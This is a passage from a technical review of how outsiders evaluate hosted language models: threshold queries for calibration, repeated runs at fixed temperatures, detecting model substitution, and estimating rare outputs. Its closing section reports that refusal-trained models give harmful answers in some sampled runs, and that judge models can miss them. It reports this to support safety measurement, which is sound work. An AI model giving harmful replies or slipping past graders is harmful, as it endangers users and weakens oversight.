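*Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (Plaud, Saillenfest and colleagues, 2026) shows how to recover information about a hidden probability from a one-word reply. The method relies on token bias and applies to questions with two possible answers, such as "true" and "false".

Let *S* be the hidden probability of "true" relative to "false". If the interface always picks the higher-scoring token, the reply "true" reveals only that *S* is at least 0.5. Adding a bias to "true" moves this cut-off. To test whether *S* is at least *t*, the evaluator sets the bias to

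b = log((1 − t) / t)

For *t* = 0.9 the bias is log(0.1 / 0.9), or about −2.2. If *S* is 0.85, "true" scores 1.73 higher than "false", so this bias flips the reply to "false". With *t* = 0.8 the bias is −1.39 and the reply stays "true". Together the two replies place *S* between 0.8 and 0.9. More queries would narrow this range, but Plaud and colleagues send only one per question and never try to recover individual probabilities.

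They estimate the calibration error by giving different thresholds to different questions. The evaluator divides the scale into *M* equal bins and the questions into *M* random groups, and tests every question in group *m* at the threshold *tₘ* = *m*/*M*. Write *Q* = 1 if the reply shows that *S* is at least the threshold and 0 otherwise, *Y* = 1 if "true" is the correct answer and 0 otherwise, and *aₘ* for the midpoint of bin *m*. The contribution of the bin between *tₘ₋₁* and *tₘ* is

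Δₘ = (average of (Y − aₘ)·Q in group m−1) − (average of (Y − aₘ)·Q in group m)

The first average covers everything above the bin's lower edge. Subtracting the second average removes everything above the upper edge, leaving only the bin. The estimated calibration error is the sum of the absolute values of the Δₘ.

For example, take five bins and 1,000 questions, with 200 in each group, and consider the bin from 0.6 to 0.8.

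- In the group tested at 0.6, 90 questions pass, and "true" is correct for 60 of them. The average is (60 × 0.3 − 30 × 0.7) / 200 = −0.015.
- In the group tested at 0.8, 50 questions pass, and "true" is correct for 40. The average is (40 × 0.3 − 10 × 0.7) / 200 = 0.025.

The difference is −0.04, and the negative sign indicates overconfidence. This value corresponds to about a fifth of all questions falling in the bin, which has a midpoint confidence of 70%, with "true" correct for half of those questions.

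The Brier score is easier to estimate. For each question, the evaluator draws a random threshold *t* between 0 and 1 and checks whether *S* is below it. If "true" is correct and *S* is below *t*, the question scores 2(1 − *t*). If "false" is correct and *S* is at least *t*, it scores 2*t*. Otherwise it scores 0. The average score has the same expected value as the Brier score from the hidden probabilities, and the random thresholds add at most 1/(3*N*) to its variance. With 1,000 questions, the thresholds contribute a standard error of at most about 0.018.

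Estimating the calibration error this way requires more data. In the paper's analysis, the mean squared error of the estimate shrinks in proportion to *N* to the power −2/5, where *N* is the number of questions, compared with −2/3 when the probabilities are visible. At those rates, cutting the squared error to a tenth takes about 316 times as many questions, rather than about 32 times as many.

Plaud and colleagues tested the method on four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. They used BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, and MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects that they converted into true-or-false questions. The models' weights are public, so the researchers could calculate ECE from the real probabilities and check each substitute against it. The table gives five of their eight comparisons, with the typical error (root mean squared error) of each estimate.

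| Model and test | ECE from real probabilities | Error: one threshold query | Error: stated confidence | Error: one sampled run | Error: eight sampled runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, BoolQ | 0.114 | 0.018 | 0.208 | 0.305 | 0.044 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU | 0.060 | 0.012 | 0.404 | 0.371 | 0.014 |
| Mistral-7B, MMLU | 0.145 | 0.001 | 0.298 | 0.274 | 0.037 |
| Gemma-2-9B, BoolQ | 0.218 | 0.025 | 0.115 | 0.110 | 0.010 |
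| Qwen2.5-7B, BoolQ | 0.346 | 0.057 | 0.143 | 0.030 | 0.002 |

The threshold query was the most accurate single-request method in six of the eight comparisons. Estimates from sampling can be very inaccurate when there are too few runs. With one run, the estimate for Llama on MMLU was off by six times the value being estimated. Stated confidence has its own calibration error, and there is no reason it should equal the error of the token probabilities. The large figures in the stated-confidence column therefore show that the two signals differ, and don't mean that the measurement failed.

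The method needs deterministic decoding. At a temperature of 1, a model with *S* = 0.85 and a bias of −2.2 replies "true" about 39% of the time instead of always replying "false". A single reply is then not a reliable test, and the evaluator again has to count repeated replies. A temperature or top-p value near 0 would solve this, but the leading reasoning models of late 2026 mostly reject or ignore both settings. It is also unclear from their providers' guides whether these models accept token bias. Plaud and colleagues avoided both problems by simulating the interface. They checked 4,000 queries with real biases, all of which gave the expected reply, and calculated the rest from known scores.

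The method has little use even where OpenAI still allows deterministic decoding. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna accept a temperature setting when reasoning is off, but they also return token probabilities in that mode, so a threshold query is unnecessary. The method suits an interface that hides probabilities but allows token bias and greedy decoding, such as a restricted service for an open-weight model. If a reasoning model accepted a bias, the bias might also apply to the word "true" throughout its reasoning, and the reply would still reflect only the probability after that one course of reasoning.

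### How the signals compare on the same answers

Zollo and colleagues give the fullest comparison for reasoning models. They tested nine open models from the Qwen, Nemotron and DeepSeek families, with up to 14 billion parameters, on two mathematics datasets and three datasets of factual questions. Some models could not follow the format for the factual questions, which left 36 combinations of model and dataset with 1,000 questions each. The researchers tried ten prompts for stated confidence and kept the best, to give the method a fair chance.

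| Signal | ECE, all | ECE, maths | ECE, factual questions | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities, whole response | 0.197 | 0.102 | 0.293 | 0.222 | 0.655 |
| Token probabilities, answer only | 0.296 | 0.147 | 0.445 | 0.297 | 0.622 |
| Stated confidence | 0.268 | 0.135 | 0.401 | 0.281 | 0.635 |
| Agreement rate, 100 runs | 0.090 | 0.037 | 0.144 | 0.125 | 0.836 |

The answer's token probability did worst on every measure, and the agreement rate did best by a wide margin. But measuring the agreement rate took 100 runs per question, which few evaluators could afford on a hosted reasoning model. All the single-response signals also became less calibrated as the questions got harder, which is expected because their scores are nearly always high.

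*How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (Del, Kängsepp et al., 2026) tests how well uncertainty estimation works with fewer samples. The study ran three open reasoning models, gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-30B-A3B and DeepSeek-R1-8B, on 17 tasks and measured AUROC, given here on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Signal | Runs | Maths | Science | Humanities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 1 | 71.3 | 73.8 | 68.5 |
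| Stated confidence, averaged | 8 | 81.4 | 78.3 | 72.6 |
| Agreement rate | 2 | 70.6 | 66.6 | 63.3 |
| Agreement rate | 8 | 79.4 | 75.5 | 71.3 |
| Both combined | 2 | 84.2 | 80.2 | 74.9 |
| Both combined | 8 | 88.4 | 82.0 | 77.0 |

In these averages, stated confidence beats agreement at equal cost, which looks like the opposite of Zollo's result. The number of runs probably explains much of the difference. With two runs, the agreement rate can only be 0.5 or 1, so it can't distinguish between most questions. Agreement was still improving at eight runs. The models and prompts also differed.

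The combined score is half the agreement rate plus half the average stated confidence. If both runs state 0.9, the score is 0.95 when their answers match and 0.70 when they don't. Two runs scored this way beat eight runs scored by agreement or stated confidence alone in all three subject areas. This is the study's most useful result for an evaluator who pays for thousands of reasoning tokens per run. It concerns only ranking, so a combined score of 0.95 doesn't mean a 95% chance of being right. AUROC on mathematics also varied with the wording of the confidence request, from 67.6 to 73.8 across six versions.

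Earlier studies of models without long reasoning also disagreed. Kim and Kang note that Tian and colleagues found stated confidence better calibrated than probabilities estimated by sampling. In *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (2024), Xiong, Hu and colleagues found that agreement among sampled answers worked better than stated confidence. A third study found that token probabilities worked better on less common questions.

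Kim and Kang suspected that such verdicts depend on the measuring procedure, so they tested five small open models on four question sets, for a total of 20 settings. They kept each model's answer, its stated confidence and the grade fixed, and changed only the text that preceded the answer when they measured its token probability. The same answers had an average probability of 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced them.

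This reversed the ranking of the signals. Stated confidence had an average AUROC of 0.702, while the token probability scored 0.568 after the bare question and 0.757 after the original prompt. Counting only statistically clear cases, the better signal changed in 8 of the 20 settings, both by AUROC and by ECE. A stricter rule for what counts as correct also moved the ECE comparison by 0.181 when the context was the bare question, but by almost nothing when it was the original prompt.

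Multiple-choice results were less sensitive. When the models saw the options and replied with a letter, which signal had the higher AUROC never changed. Kim and Kang did not test closed models or models that reason before answering, so the size of the effect for those models is unknown. Their results still give reason to doubt a general claim that token probabilities are better or worse than stated confidence, unless the author reports the full prompt, the grading rule and the bins.

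### What hidden probabilities prevent

When a provider hides token probabilities, outsiders cannot measure how well calibrated those probabilities are. They can still use the model's text output to measure the calibration of its stated confidence and of the agreement among its repeated answers. How much an evaluator loses therefore depends on how informative the hidden probabilities would have been.

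When a model answers without reasoning, hiding its token probabilities removes useful information about whether its answers are correct. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, tested four such models, including GPT-4o, on two multiple-choice sets. Token probabilities separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.80, while confidence stated on a numerical scale reached 0.51 to 0.68. On one set, one model gave a confidence of 100 in more than 98% of its replies, which left too little variation to analyse.

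There is much less reason to use the final token's probability with a reasoning model, because the reasoning has usually settled the answer by then. In the earlier invented example, the final-token probability of whichever answer the model gives averages about 0.90, but if A is correct, the model is right in only 59% of runs. An evaluator who received that probability for every reply would mostly learn that the model's final answer tends to match the reasoning before it.

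The experimental results agree with this. Kumaran also tested four reasoning models and had answer-token probabilities for two of them, including a preview of Gemini 3 Flash. Stated confidence separated right from wrong answers better than token probabilities did in four of seven comparisons, and whether an answer was correct explained under 1% of the variation in the token probabilities. Zollo's answer-only ECE of 0.296 is consistent with these results.

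Probabilities for every token of the reasoning might be more useful, but the evidence is mixed. In Zollo's tests, the whole-response score was better calibrated than stated confidence, and correcting it with pairs of runs cut its ECE from 19.7% to 6.9%. The correction did not always transfer, and between two mathematics datasets it made calibration worse than no correction. Li and colleagues tested eight open models on mathematics and found average ECEs of 33% to 42% for three whole-response scores, compared with 35% for stated confidence. Their own method, which counts the tokens where two models' predictions strongly diverge, achieved 13%. A version for closed models runs two outside models on the reasoning text, so it needs no probabilities from the tested model. On DeepSeek-V3.2, it lowered the ECE of the model's stated confidence from 32–40% to 14–16%. To use it on a leading hosted model,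 an evaluator would need the raw reasoning more than the token probabilities.

There is also a good argument that stated confidence is the right thing to measure even when token probabilities are available. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that users and the software agents that act on a model's output receive only the text. If the answers a medical assistant gives with 95% confidence are right 70% of the time, a well-calibrated probability inside the network doesn't help the patient. Token probabilities matter to people who study the model or build systems that can read them.

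A model's stated confidence seems to reflect how ready it is to stand by its answer, which only partly depends on the evidence for that answer. Kumaran had models answer a question and state their confidence, then decide in a separate step whether to give the answer to a user or say "I don't know". Across eight models, stated confidence predicted this decision better than it predicted correctness, by an average of 0.16 in AUROC. For the models without reasoning, Kumaran then tested whether stated confidence was just a noisy estimate of correctness by removing the part that token probabilities could account for. The remainder still predicted the decision (median AUROC 0.64) but predicted correctness no better than chance (0.49).

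Kim and Kang's results fit that reading. They replaced a model's answer with one they had chosen and had the model state a probability for it. The stated probability was on average only 0.056 higher for the correct answer than for a plausible wrong one, and in 22% of pairs it was lower. Stated confidence is therefore a poor guide to whether an answer is correct, but people will still act on it, so its errors are worth measuring. Most users, however, never ask for a percentage and respond instead to phrases such as "I'm fairly sure", to hedging and to refusals. A test that prompts for numbers doesn't show whether those signals are calibrated.

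For a hosted reasoning model, a workable test might ask 500 questions of varied difficulty twice each, requesting a confidence every time. Those 1,000 runs give the ECE, Brier score and AUROC of stated confidence, the share of pairs that agree, and the combined ranking that Del and colleagues recommend. Running 100 of the questions another 20 times each would triple the total cost and, if the evaluator splits the runs as described above, give agreement rates precise enough for a rough calibration plot. With only 100 questions, the plot could support at most four or five bins.

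## Getting repeatable scores when the temperature is fixed

Evaluators used to lower the temperature to make runs nearly identical, raise it to get more varied attempts for tests that count the best of many, and try several values to see how much a result depended on random sampling. The leading hosted models of late 2026 mostly reject or ignore the setting, so evaluators have to repeat runs at the provider's temperature instead. Repetition works well for average scores, though the extra runs add cost. It works less well for best-of-many tests, and it can't show how the model would behave at other temperatures.

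### What a temperature of zero provided

A temperature of zero should give the same reply every time, but hosted models only came close. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, recounts that Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, got 80 different replies from 1,000 runs of a large open-weight model at temperature zero. Servers process customers' requests in batches, and the batch size can affect rounding in the calculation. When two tokens have almost equal scores, a rounding difference can change which one ranks first, and the replies diverge from there. Software that removes the effect of batch size made all 1,000 replies identical, but settings of this kind cut the server's output by about a third.

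*Same Patient, Different Order* (2026), a study of medical software agents, found that runs at temperature zero repeated exactly when the server had no other traffic. With other traffic, 4 of 12 test cases produced more than one distinct reply in 20 runs. *ReasonBENCH* (2025) also found that reasoning scores varied between runs at temperature zero.

Papers still report scores at temperature zero, even for some models that don't accept that setting. *M-GATE* (2026), a test of grammar and translation in many languages, runs such reasoning models at their default temperature and lists the results under temperature zero with an asterisk. It runs the translation task only once, so the published translation score for each of those models is a single random draw.

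Even perfectly repeatable replies would not make a score more accurate. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise. In Miller's example, a model answers true-or-false questions with a single token, and its solve rates (the probability of a correct answer in one run) are spread evenly from 0 to 1. At temperature zero the model always gives its likelier answer, so every solve rate above 0.5 becomes 1 and every lower one becomes 0. Repeated runs then agree, but the variance between questions triples from 1/12 to 1/4. This equals the total variance of a single run at a temperature of 1, so the evaluator gains no precision, and extra runs can no longer add any.

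The average can shift as well. If the solve rates are spread evenly from 1/3 to 1, moving to temperature zero raises the expected score from 67% to 75%.

### Averaging over repeated runs

Miller's alternative is to leave the temperature alone and run each question several times. The error in the average score then has two parts. One comes from the choice of questions, since a different set might have been easier or harder. The other comes from sampling: a question with solve rate *p* scores 1 or 0 in a single run, with a variance of *p*(1 − *p*), and averaging *K* runs divides this by *K*. For *n* questions run *K* times each,

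variance of the average score = (Var(p) + E[p(1 − p)] / K) / n

where Var(p) is the variance of the solve rates across questions and E[p(1 − p)] is the average sampling variance. The standard error is the square root of the result.

For 200 questions with solve rates p spread evenly from 0 to 1, Var(p) is 1/12 and E[p(1 − p)] is 1/6. With one run per question, the variance of the mean score is their sum divided by 200, or 0.25 / 200, which gives a standard error of 3.5 percentage points.

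| Runs per question | Total runs | Standard error, as a sample of similar questions | Standard error, for these 200 questions only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 3.5 | 2.9 |
| 2 | 400 | 2.9 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 2.4 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 2,000 | 2.2 | 0.9 |
| 20 | 4,000 | 2.1 | 0.6 |
| Solve rates known exactly | | 2.0 | 0 |

The third column is the one to report if the 200 questions represent a wider skill. The last column leaves out Var(p) and measures repeatability, which is how closely a second evaluator's score would match the first on the same questions. If two evaluators each run the set once, their scores will differ by no more than 8 points in 95% of cases. With five runs per question, that limit falls to 3.6 points.

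When a model answers a multiple-choice question immediately and token probabilities are available, the probability of the correct letter is the solve rate, so one request per question gives it without sampling error. A model that reasons before answering still needs repeated runs.

To calculate the standard error, the evaluator should first average each question's runs and then measure the spread of the 200 averages. Treating five runs of 200 questions as 1,000 independent results would give a standard error of 1.6 points in this example, but the correct figure is 2.4 for similar questions and 1.3 for these 200. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (Zhou, 2026) found the same problem in real data from 99 programming problems, where pooling the runs made the interval about half as wide as it should have been for new problems and about twice as wide as necessary for the existing ones.

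### Choosing the number of runs

New questions reduce the error more than repeats do. With 1,000 runs, asking 1,000 questions once each would give a standard error of 1.6 points, compared with 2.4 points for asking 200 questions five times each. Evaluators who have unused questions of the same quality should run those before repeating any.

Good questions cost money to write and check, however. If a new question costs *c*ₚ and a run costs *c*ᵣ, the number of runs per question that gives the smallest error for a fixed budget is

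K = √( E[p(1 − p)] · cₚ / (Var(p) · cᵣ) )

Zhou derives this rule. In the evenly spread example, the ratio of the two variances is 2, so if a question costs as much as 50 runs, the best number of runs per question is √(2 × 50) = 10. The exact choice matters little, because using 5 or 20 runs on the same budget raises the standard error by only about 3%.

Often the set of questions is fixed, and the evaluator only has to choose how many times to run it. A reasonable number of runs is five times the ratio of E[p(1 − p)] to Var(p), where p is a question's solve rate, because this brings the standard error within 10% of the minimum achievable by adding runs. If solve rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, this means ten runs.

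Real tests may need fewer repeated runs than the example with evenly spread solve rates. Zhou ran 16 models five times with each of two prompts and found that repetition could narrow the confidence interval by 14% for the median model and by 23% at most, compared with a limit of 42% in the example. Repetition helps less on real tests because solve rates are often close to 0 or 1, where repeated runs nearly always agree.

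A pilot with two runs per question is enough to estimate both variances. Two runs of a question disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), so half the share of questions with disagreements estimates E[p(1 − p)]. If the runs disagree on 12% of questions, the estimate is 0.06. If the average score is 70%, a single run has a total variance of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, which leaves 0.15 for Var(p). The ratio of E[p(1 − p)] to Var(p) is then 0.4, and the two runs already made are sufficient. The share of disagreements also measures how much the results depend on sampling at the provider's temperature, though not at any other.

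Repeated runs help more when comparing two models on the same questions than when scoring one model. The same questions tend to be hard for both models, so taking the difference question by question cancels part of the variance between questions and leaves a larger share from sampling. If both models have evenly spread solve rates with a correlation of 0.5, using five runs instead of one reduces the standard error of the difference from 4.6 to 2.7 points, a cut of 40%, compared with 32% for a single model's score. Many published rankings are too close to settle without repeated, question-by-question comparisons. In Zhou's data, 12 of 15 neighbouring pairs on the leaderboard were statistically indistinguishable.

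For a score that others can reproduce, the last column of the table is a better guide than the rule above. Increasing the number of runs from five to ten barely improves the estimate of general skill, but it brings two evaluators' results noticeably closer together.

### Best-of-many scores

Some tests count a task as solved if any of *k* attempts succeeds, a measure called pass@k. It suits programming and formal mathematics, where a program can check each attempt. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) used it to test Codex, OpenAI's early programming model. The largest version solved 28.8% of 164 Python problems with one attempt per problem and 70.2% with 100 attempts.

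The obvious way to calculate pass@k from a limited number of runs is biased. If 2 of 10 runs succeed, the estimated solve rate is 0.2, which suggests a pass@5 of 1 − 0.8⁵ = 0.67. Chen and colleagues instead calculate the chance that a random choice of *k* runs from the *n* available would contain at least one of the *c* successes:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. For 2 successes in 10 runs, the formula gives 1 − 56/252 = 0.78. It works at whatever temperature the provider uses.

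Chen and colleagues found that the best temperature rose with the number of attempts. For a Codex model with 679 million parameters, it was 0.2 for one attempt and 0.8 for a hundred. They attributed this to the greater variety of attempts at higher temperatures, but Jeong (2026) shows in *When Does the Best Sampling Temperature Rise with the Budget?* that variety alone can't explain it. If each attempt at a task succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. This chance rises with *p*, so the temperature that gives the highest *p* is best for any number of attempts. The best temperature for a whole test can therefore change with the number of attempts only because different tasks favour different temperatures.

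Jeong illustrates this with an invented test, half easy tasks and half hard ones. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 lowers the solve rate per attempt from 0.60 to 0.30 on easy tasks and raises it from 0.25 to 0.40 on hard ones. With one attempt, the best temperature is 0, because the easy tasks lose more than the hard ones gain. With ten attempts, the model would solve nearly all the easy tasks at any of these temperatures, so the hard ones matter more and the best temperature is 0.67. An evaluator who had to use a temperature of 1 would measure 35.0% with one attempt and 98.3% with ten, compared with 42.5% and 99.0% at the best temperatures. Jeong also constructs a test on which the best temperature falls as attempts increase, so it does not always rise as it did for Codex.

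Work on newer models suggests that temperature has little effect on average scores but a larger effect on best-of-many scores. In *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling*, Wu, Mirhoseini and Tambe (2025) tested four small Qwen3 models on mathematics, programming and social reasoning. They made 1,024 attempts per question at each of 12 temperatures from 0.1 to 1.2, and one attempt at zero. The 4-billion-parameter model's average accuracy was almost the same at every temperature, but some hard questions were solvable at one temperature and apparently not at another. Pooling all the temperatures raised the share of questions solved at least once by 7.3 points, compared with 1,024 attempts at 0.6.

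Pooling also meant about 12 times as many attempts, so Wu and colleagues checked whether the extra attempts explained the gain. They ran one model 13,312 times per question at a single temperature. After they discounted correct answers that rested on invalid reasoning, this solved no more questions than 1,024 attempts had. Some of their individual cases are weak evidence. For example, a model solved one question twice in 1,024 attempts at temperature 0.7 and never at 0.9, a difference that could easily be chance.

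Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026), in *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, measured more precisely how much fixing the temperature lowers performance. They sampled four open models of up to about 20 billion parameters, typically 1,500 times per question at each of 16 to 38 temperatures. The best possible mix of temperatures beat every fixed temperature by about 10% for at least some numbers of attempts. Choosing one temperature to suit the number of attempts recovered much of that gain.

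An evaluator of a leading hosted model cannot choose the temperature or mix several. If these results carry over, pass@k scores may be up to about a tenth lower than the model could reach with the best settings. Only the providers can check this, because it requires changing the temperature. An evaluator who wants to know the most a model could do should therefore treat pass@k at the fixed temperature as a lower bound.

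### What the provider's own setting measures

Customers can't change the temperature either, which is a strong argument for testing at the provider's setting. Samples taken at that setting give an unbiased estimate of how often the product sold through that endpoint gets a question right. A score at temperature zero would describe a configuration that no customer can use. Even the best-of-many figure is a suitable measure of what a customer could get from the product by trying repeatedly.

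When the provider fixes the sampling settings, the evaluator cannot learn how the model behaves under others. This matters if the provider later changes its defaults, uses the model internally with different settings, or loses control of the weights. If two providers fix different settings, part of the gap between their models' scores may also come from the settings, and the evaluator cannot tell how much.

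Some settings may not be public. In the OpenAI forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a user reported a fixed top-p of 0.98, which OpenAI has not confirmed there. If this cutoff exists, it affects more text than the number suggests. For example, if it removes an average of 0.5% of the probability at each step, a 1,000-token reply generated without it would contain about five of the removed tokens. Some would be harmless variations and others mistakes, so the cutoff may well raise accuracy. It would also hide rare behaviour, which the next section covers.

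If a model returns token probabilities when reasoning is off, an evaluator could test whether unlikely tokens are cut off before sampling. The evaluator would sample repeatedly from a prompt where the most likely tokens already add up to more than 98% and a further token has a reported probability of 0.5%. Without a cut, that token should appear about ten times in 2,000 draws, and the chance of never seeing it is about one in 20,000. The test works only if the interface reports probabilities calculated before any cut. Without token probabilities, the evaluator doesn't know which tokens should have appeared.

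### When the model behind a name changes

Repeated runs give a meaningful average only if they all reach the same model. Google released Gemini 3.7 Flash on 13 August 2026, and on 8 October it began routing all requests for that model to Gemini 3.8 Flash. An evaluator who started a long test in September and finished it in late October would have averaged two models under one name. Google announced the change in its release notes, as it had in March when it redirected requests for Gemini 3 Pro Preview to version 3.1, so evaluators can catch such changes by reading the notes during a test.

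Other changes go unannounced, sometimes because the provider doesn't know about them. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) distinguishes replacing one model with another from changes in an endpoint that the provider still considers to be serving the same model. In 2025, faults in Anthropic's infrastructure degraded Claude's replies for weeks before anyone identified them. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) reports that the faults affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at their peak.

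The order of the runs can make a change in a hosted model's behavior easier to notice. An evaluator who needs ten runs per question can go through the whole set ten times, instead of running each question ten times in a row. A change partway through then appears as a shift in scores between one pass and the next. When comparing two models, the evaluator can alternate between them on the same days.

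### Detecting changes from token probabilities

A change too small to affect a benchmark score can still show up in token probabilities. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) send the single letter "x" as the prompt, request one token of output, and record the log-probabilities of the most likely tokens. Fine-tuning, compression and most other modifications alter weights throughout the network, so they tend to shift these log-probabilities even when the prompt is unrelated to the purpose of the change.

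Log-probabilities also fluctuate between identical requests, for the same reasons that replies vary at temperature zero, so the method compares averages. It sends the prompt ten times on each of two dates, averages each token's log-probability for each date, and takes the mean absolute difference between the two sets of averages. Randomly reassigning the 20 replies to two groups, as in the temperature check described earlier, shows whether the difference could be due to chance.

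Comparing log-probabilities takes far fewer requests than counting replies. Suppose, in a hypothetical case, that an update raises a token's probability from 0.30 to 0.31. Detecting this change at two standard errors by counting replies would take about 17,000 draws from each version. The log-probability rises by 0.033, and if it varies between requests with a standard deviation of 0.05, about 19 requests to each version are enough.

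Chauvin and colleagues tested log-probability tracking on 290 altered versions of five small open models. They could detect a single step of fine-tuning, or the removal of 0.1% of the weights. Model equality testing, which compares the texts of many replies, was similarly reliable only when half the weights had been removed. At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly checks would cost $0.14 a year with log-probability tracking, $146 with model equality testing, and $332 with repeatedly asking 100 multiple-choice questions.

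The researchers then monitored 189 commercial endpoints every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. All but three involved open-weight models, and none involved the 19 OpenAI endpoints they monitored. They had no independent record to check most of the suspected changes against. Two hosting companies declined to give details, and two others didn't reply. The method can't distinguish a new model from new hardware.

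The method's main limitation is that it needs log-probabilities, which only 164 of the 710 endpoints that responded on OpenRouter (23%) returned in 2025. Those endpoints included GPT-4.1 and all of xAI's available models. Among the leading models of late 2026, the method could track only the OpenAI models that can run with reasoning off.

### Detecting changes from text alone

Benchmark scores are a poor way to detect that a provider has substituted a different model. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) compared models with quantized versions, which store the weights at lower precision to save money. Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% on the academic test MMLU, and its quantized version scored 77.8%. Programs trained to recognise a model by its writing style did no better than guessing when telling such pairs apart. If a provider also hides the temperature, the auditor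 can't tell whether a lower score comes from a different model or a different setting.

More specialised tests do better, but each has a requirement that the leading hosted models fail to meet.

| Test | What the evaluator needs | What it detected | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Border inputs | Lowest temperature, first token visible | One step of fine-tuning, less reliably than larger changes | About $2 a year for hourly checks |
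| One-word answers | Trusted copy of the model to compare with, reasoning off | A different model | Up to a few cents per check |
| *API-TAIL* | The claimed model's weights | A different model answering 10% of requests | Under $0.16 per check, plus computing |

The border-input method, from the 2026 paper by Chauvin and colleagues, searches for prompts on which two tokens are almost tied as the model's most likely first token. At a very low temperature, a tiny change in the tokens' scores greatly changes how often each one appears. If an update raises one tied token's score by 0.02, its share of the replies rises from 50% to 88% at a temperature of 0.01. At a temperature of 1, it rises only to 50.5%, a change too small to detect with any affordable number of samples. The method found usable prompts on 78% of 131 endpoints, but it requires control of the temperature, which Anthropic and Google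 have withdrawn. It also failed on two endpoints that hid the model's reasoning, because the first token the model generated was not visible.

*One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) describes a test, run at a temperature of 1, of whether a model is the one it is claimed to be. The test asks for a random number, colour, animal and so on in four languages, then compares the distribution of one-word answers with one from a trusted source. These distributions differ between models. Qwen3-Max, for example, answered 42 every time when asked for a number from 1 to 100. With all 40 prompts, the test can be set to wrongly reject 7.3% of genuine models and accept the same share of impostors. With eight prompts and about 120 requests, both rates rise to 10.6%. The test could work for Claude Opus 5 with reasoning off, but Bruckner excluded models that always reason and left a version for their final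 answers to future work.

*API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, tests for model substitution when the auditor doesn't know the temperature. The auditor runs the claimed model locally and measures how surprising each reply from the endpoint would be if that model had written it. A different temperature or system prompt tends to shift all the replies together, so the method fits one temperature to the whole batch and then counts the replies that still look abnormal. With 200 requests, it detected a 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 test settings, and raised false alarms on honest endpoints in at most 6.9% of checks. Two earlier text-only tests, including model equality testing, detected none of these substitutions in the settings where TokenRhythm compared them. API-TAIL completely missed one case, in which the substitute was the previous release of the same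 model. It can check companies that host open-weight models, but not OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, whose weights are private.

When a reasoning model has a fixed temperature and hidden reasoning, the evaluator can still rerun a set of questions at intervals and compare the scores. In the evenly spread example, running 200 questions five times each on each date would detect a change of about 3.6 points, and running them 20 times each would detect a change of about 1.8. Questions that the model solves about half the time are the most sensitive, and a set of only those would need about a third fewer runs to detect the same shift in difficulty. The evaluator should use pilot runs to choose these questions and new runs to measure the baseline, because the model will have solved some of them about half the time in the pilot only by chance.

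## Estimating the probability of rare behaviour

A model can refuse a dangerous request thousands of times and then comply, because each run draws its tokens at random. The elicitation probability is the probability that a given prompt produces a particular behaviour in a single run. Very small values still matter for a popular product. If people send a million prompts a day, each with a one-in-a-million probability of eliciting a harmful reply, the model will give about one harmful reply a day.

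Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent 313 harmful requests to five small open models trained to refuse such requests. With one greedy reply per request, Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. After 10,000 runs of each request at a temperature of 1, it had answered 74.0% of them harmfully at least once. For Phi-4, the share rose from 1.0% to 27.1%. With few runs per request, Llama gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B, but after about 1,000 runs per request it had given harmful answers to more.

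### Counting harmful replies to one prompt

Suppose *N* runs of a prompt show no instance of the behaviour. If the elicitation probability is *p* and the runs are independent, the chance of this is (1 − *p*) to the power *N*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ᴺ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / N ≈ 3 / N

A thousand runs without an instance therefore rule out probabilities above about 0.3%. A bound of one in a million takes three million runs.

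Anthropic charges $20 per million output tokens for Claude Opus 5.5. At 500 output tokens a run, each run costs one cent, so the three million runs cost $30,000 for a single prompt. Batch processing halves the price. But 500 tokens may be too few, because users can't turn off the model's reasoning. If runs average 2,000 tokens with reasoning, the cost is $120,000, or $60,000 in batches.

Estimating a probability takes more runs than bounding it. The relative standard error of a count is about one divided by the square root of the number of instances, so getting it down to 10% takes about 100 instances, or a million runs if the probability is 1 in 10,000. With ten instances in 10,000 runs, the exact 95% interval is 0.05% to 0.18%. Measuring common behaviour takes far fewer runs. Braun, Grebe and colleagues (2026), in *Fighting Fire with Fire*, sent each of their selected questions to hosted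 Claude, Gemini and GPT models 30 times and relied only on the returned answers. If all 30 answers match, the one-sided 95% lower bound on the probability of that answer is 0.905.

At these rates, grading errors can outnumber real instances. Evaluators usually have another language model judge the replies, since there are too many for people to read. If one reply in a million is harmful and the judge wrongly flags one safe reply in 10,000, three million runs produce about 300 false alarms and three harmful replies. People can check 300 flagged replies, but they won't see the harmful replies that the judge passed. If the judge misses half of all harmful replies, the upper bound doubles to 6/*N*.

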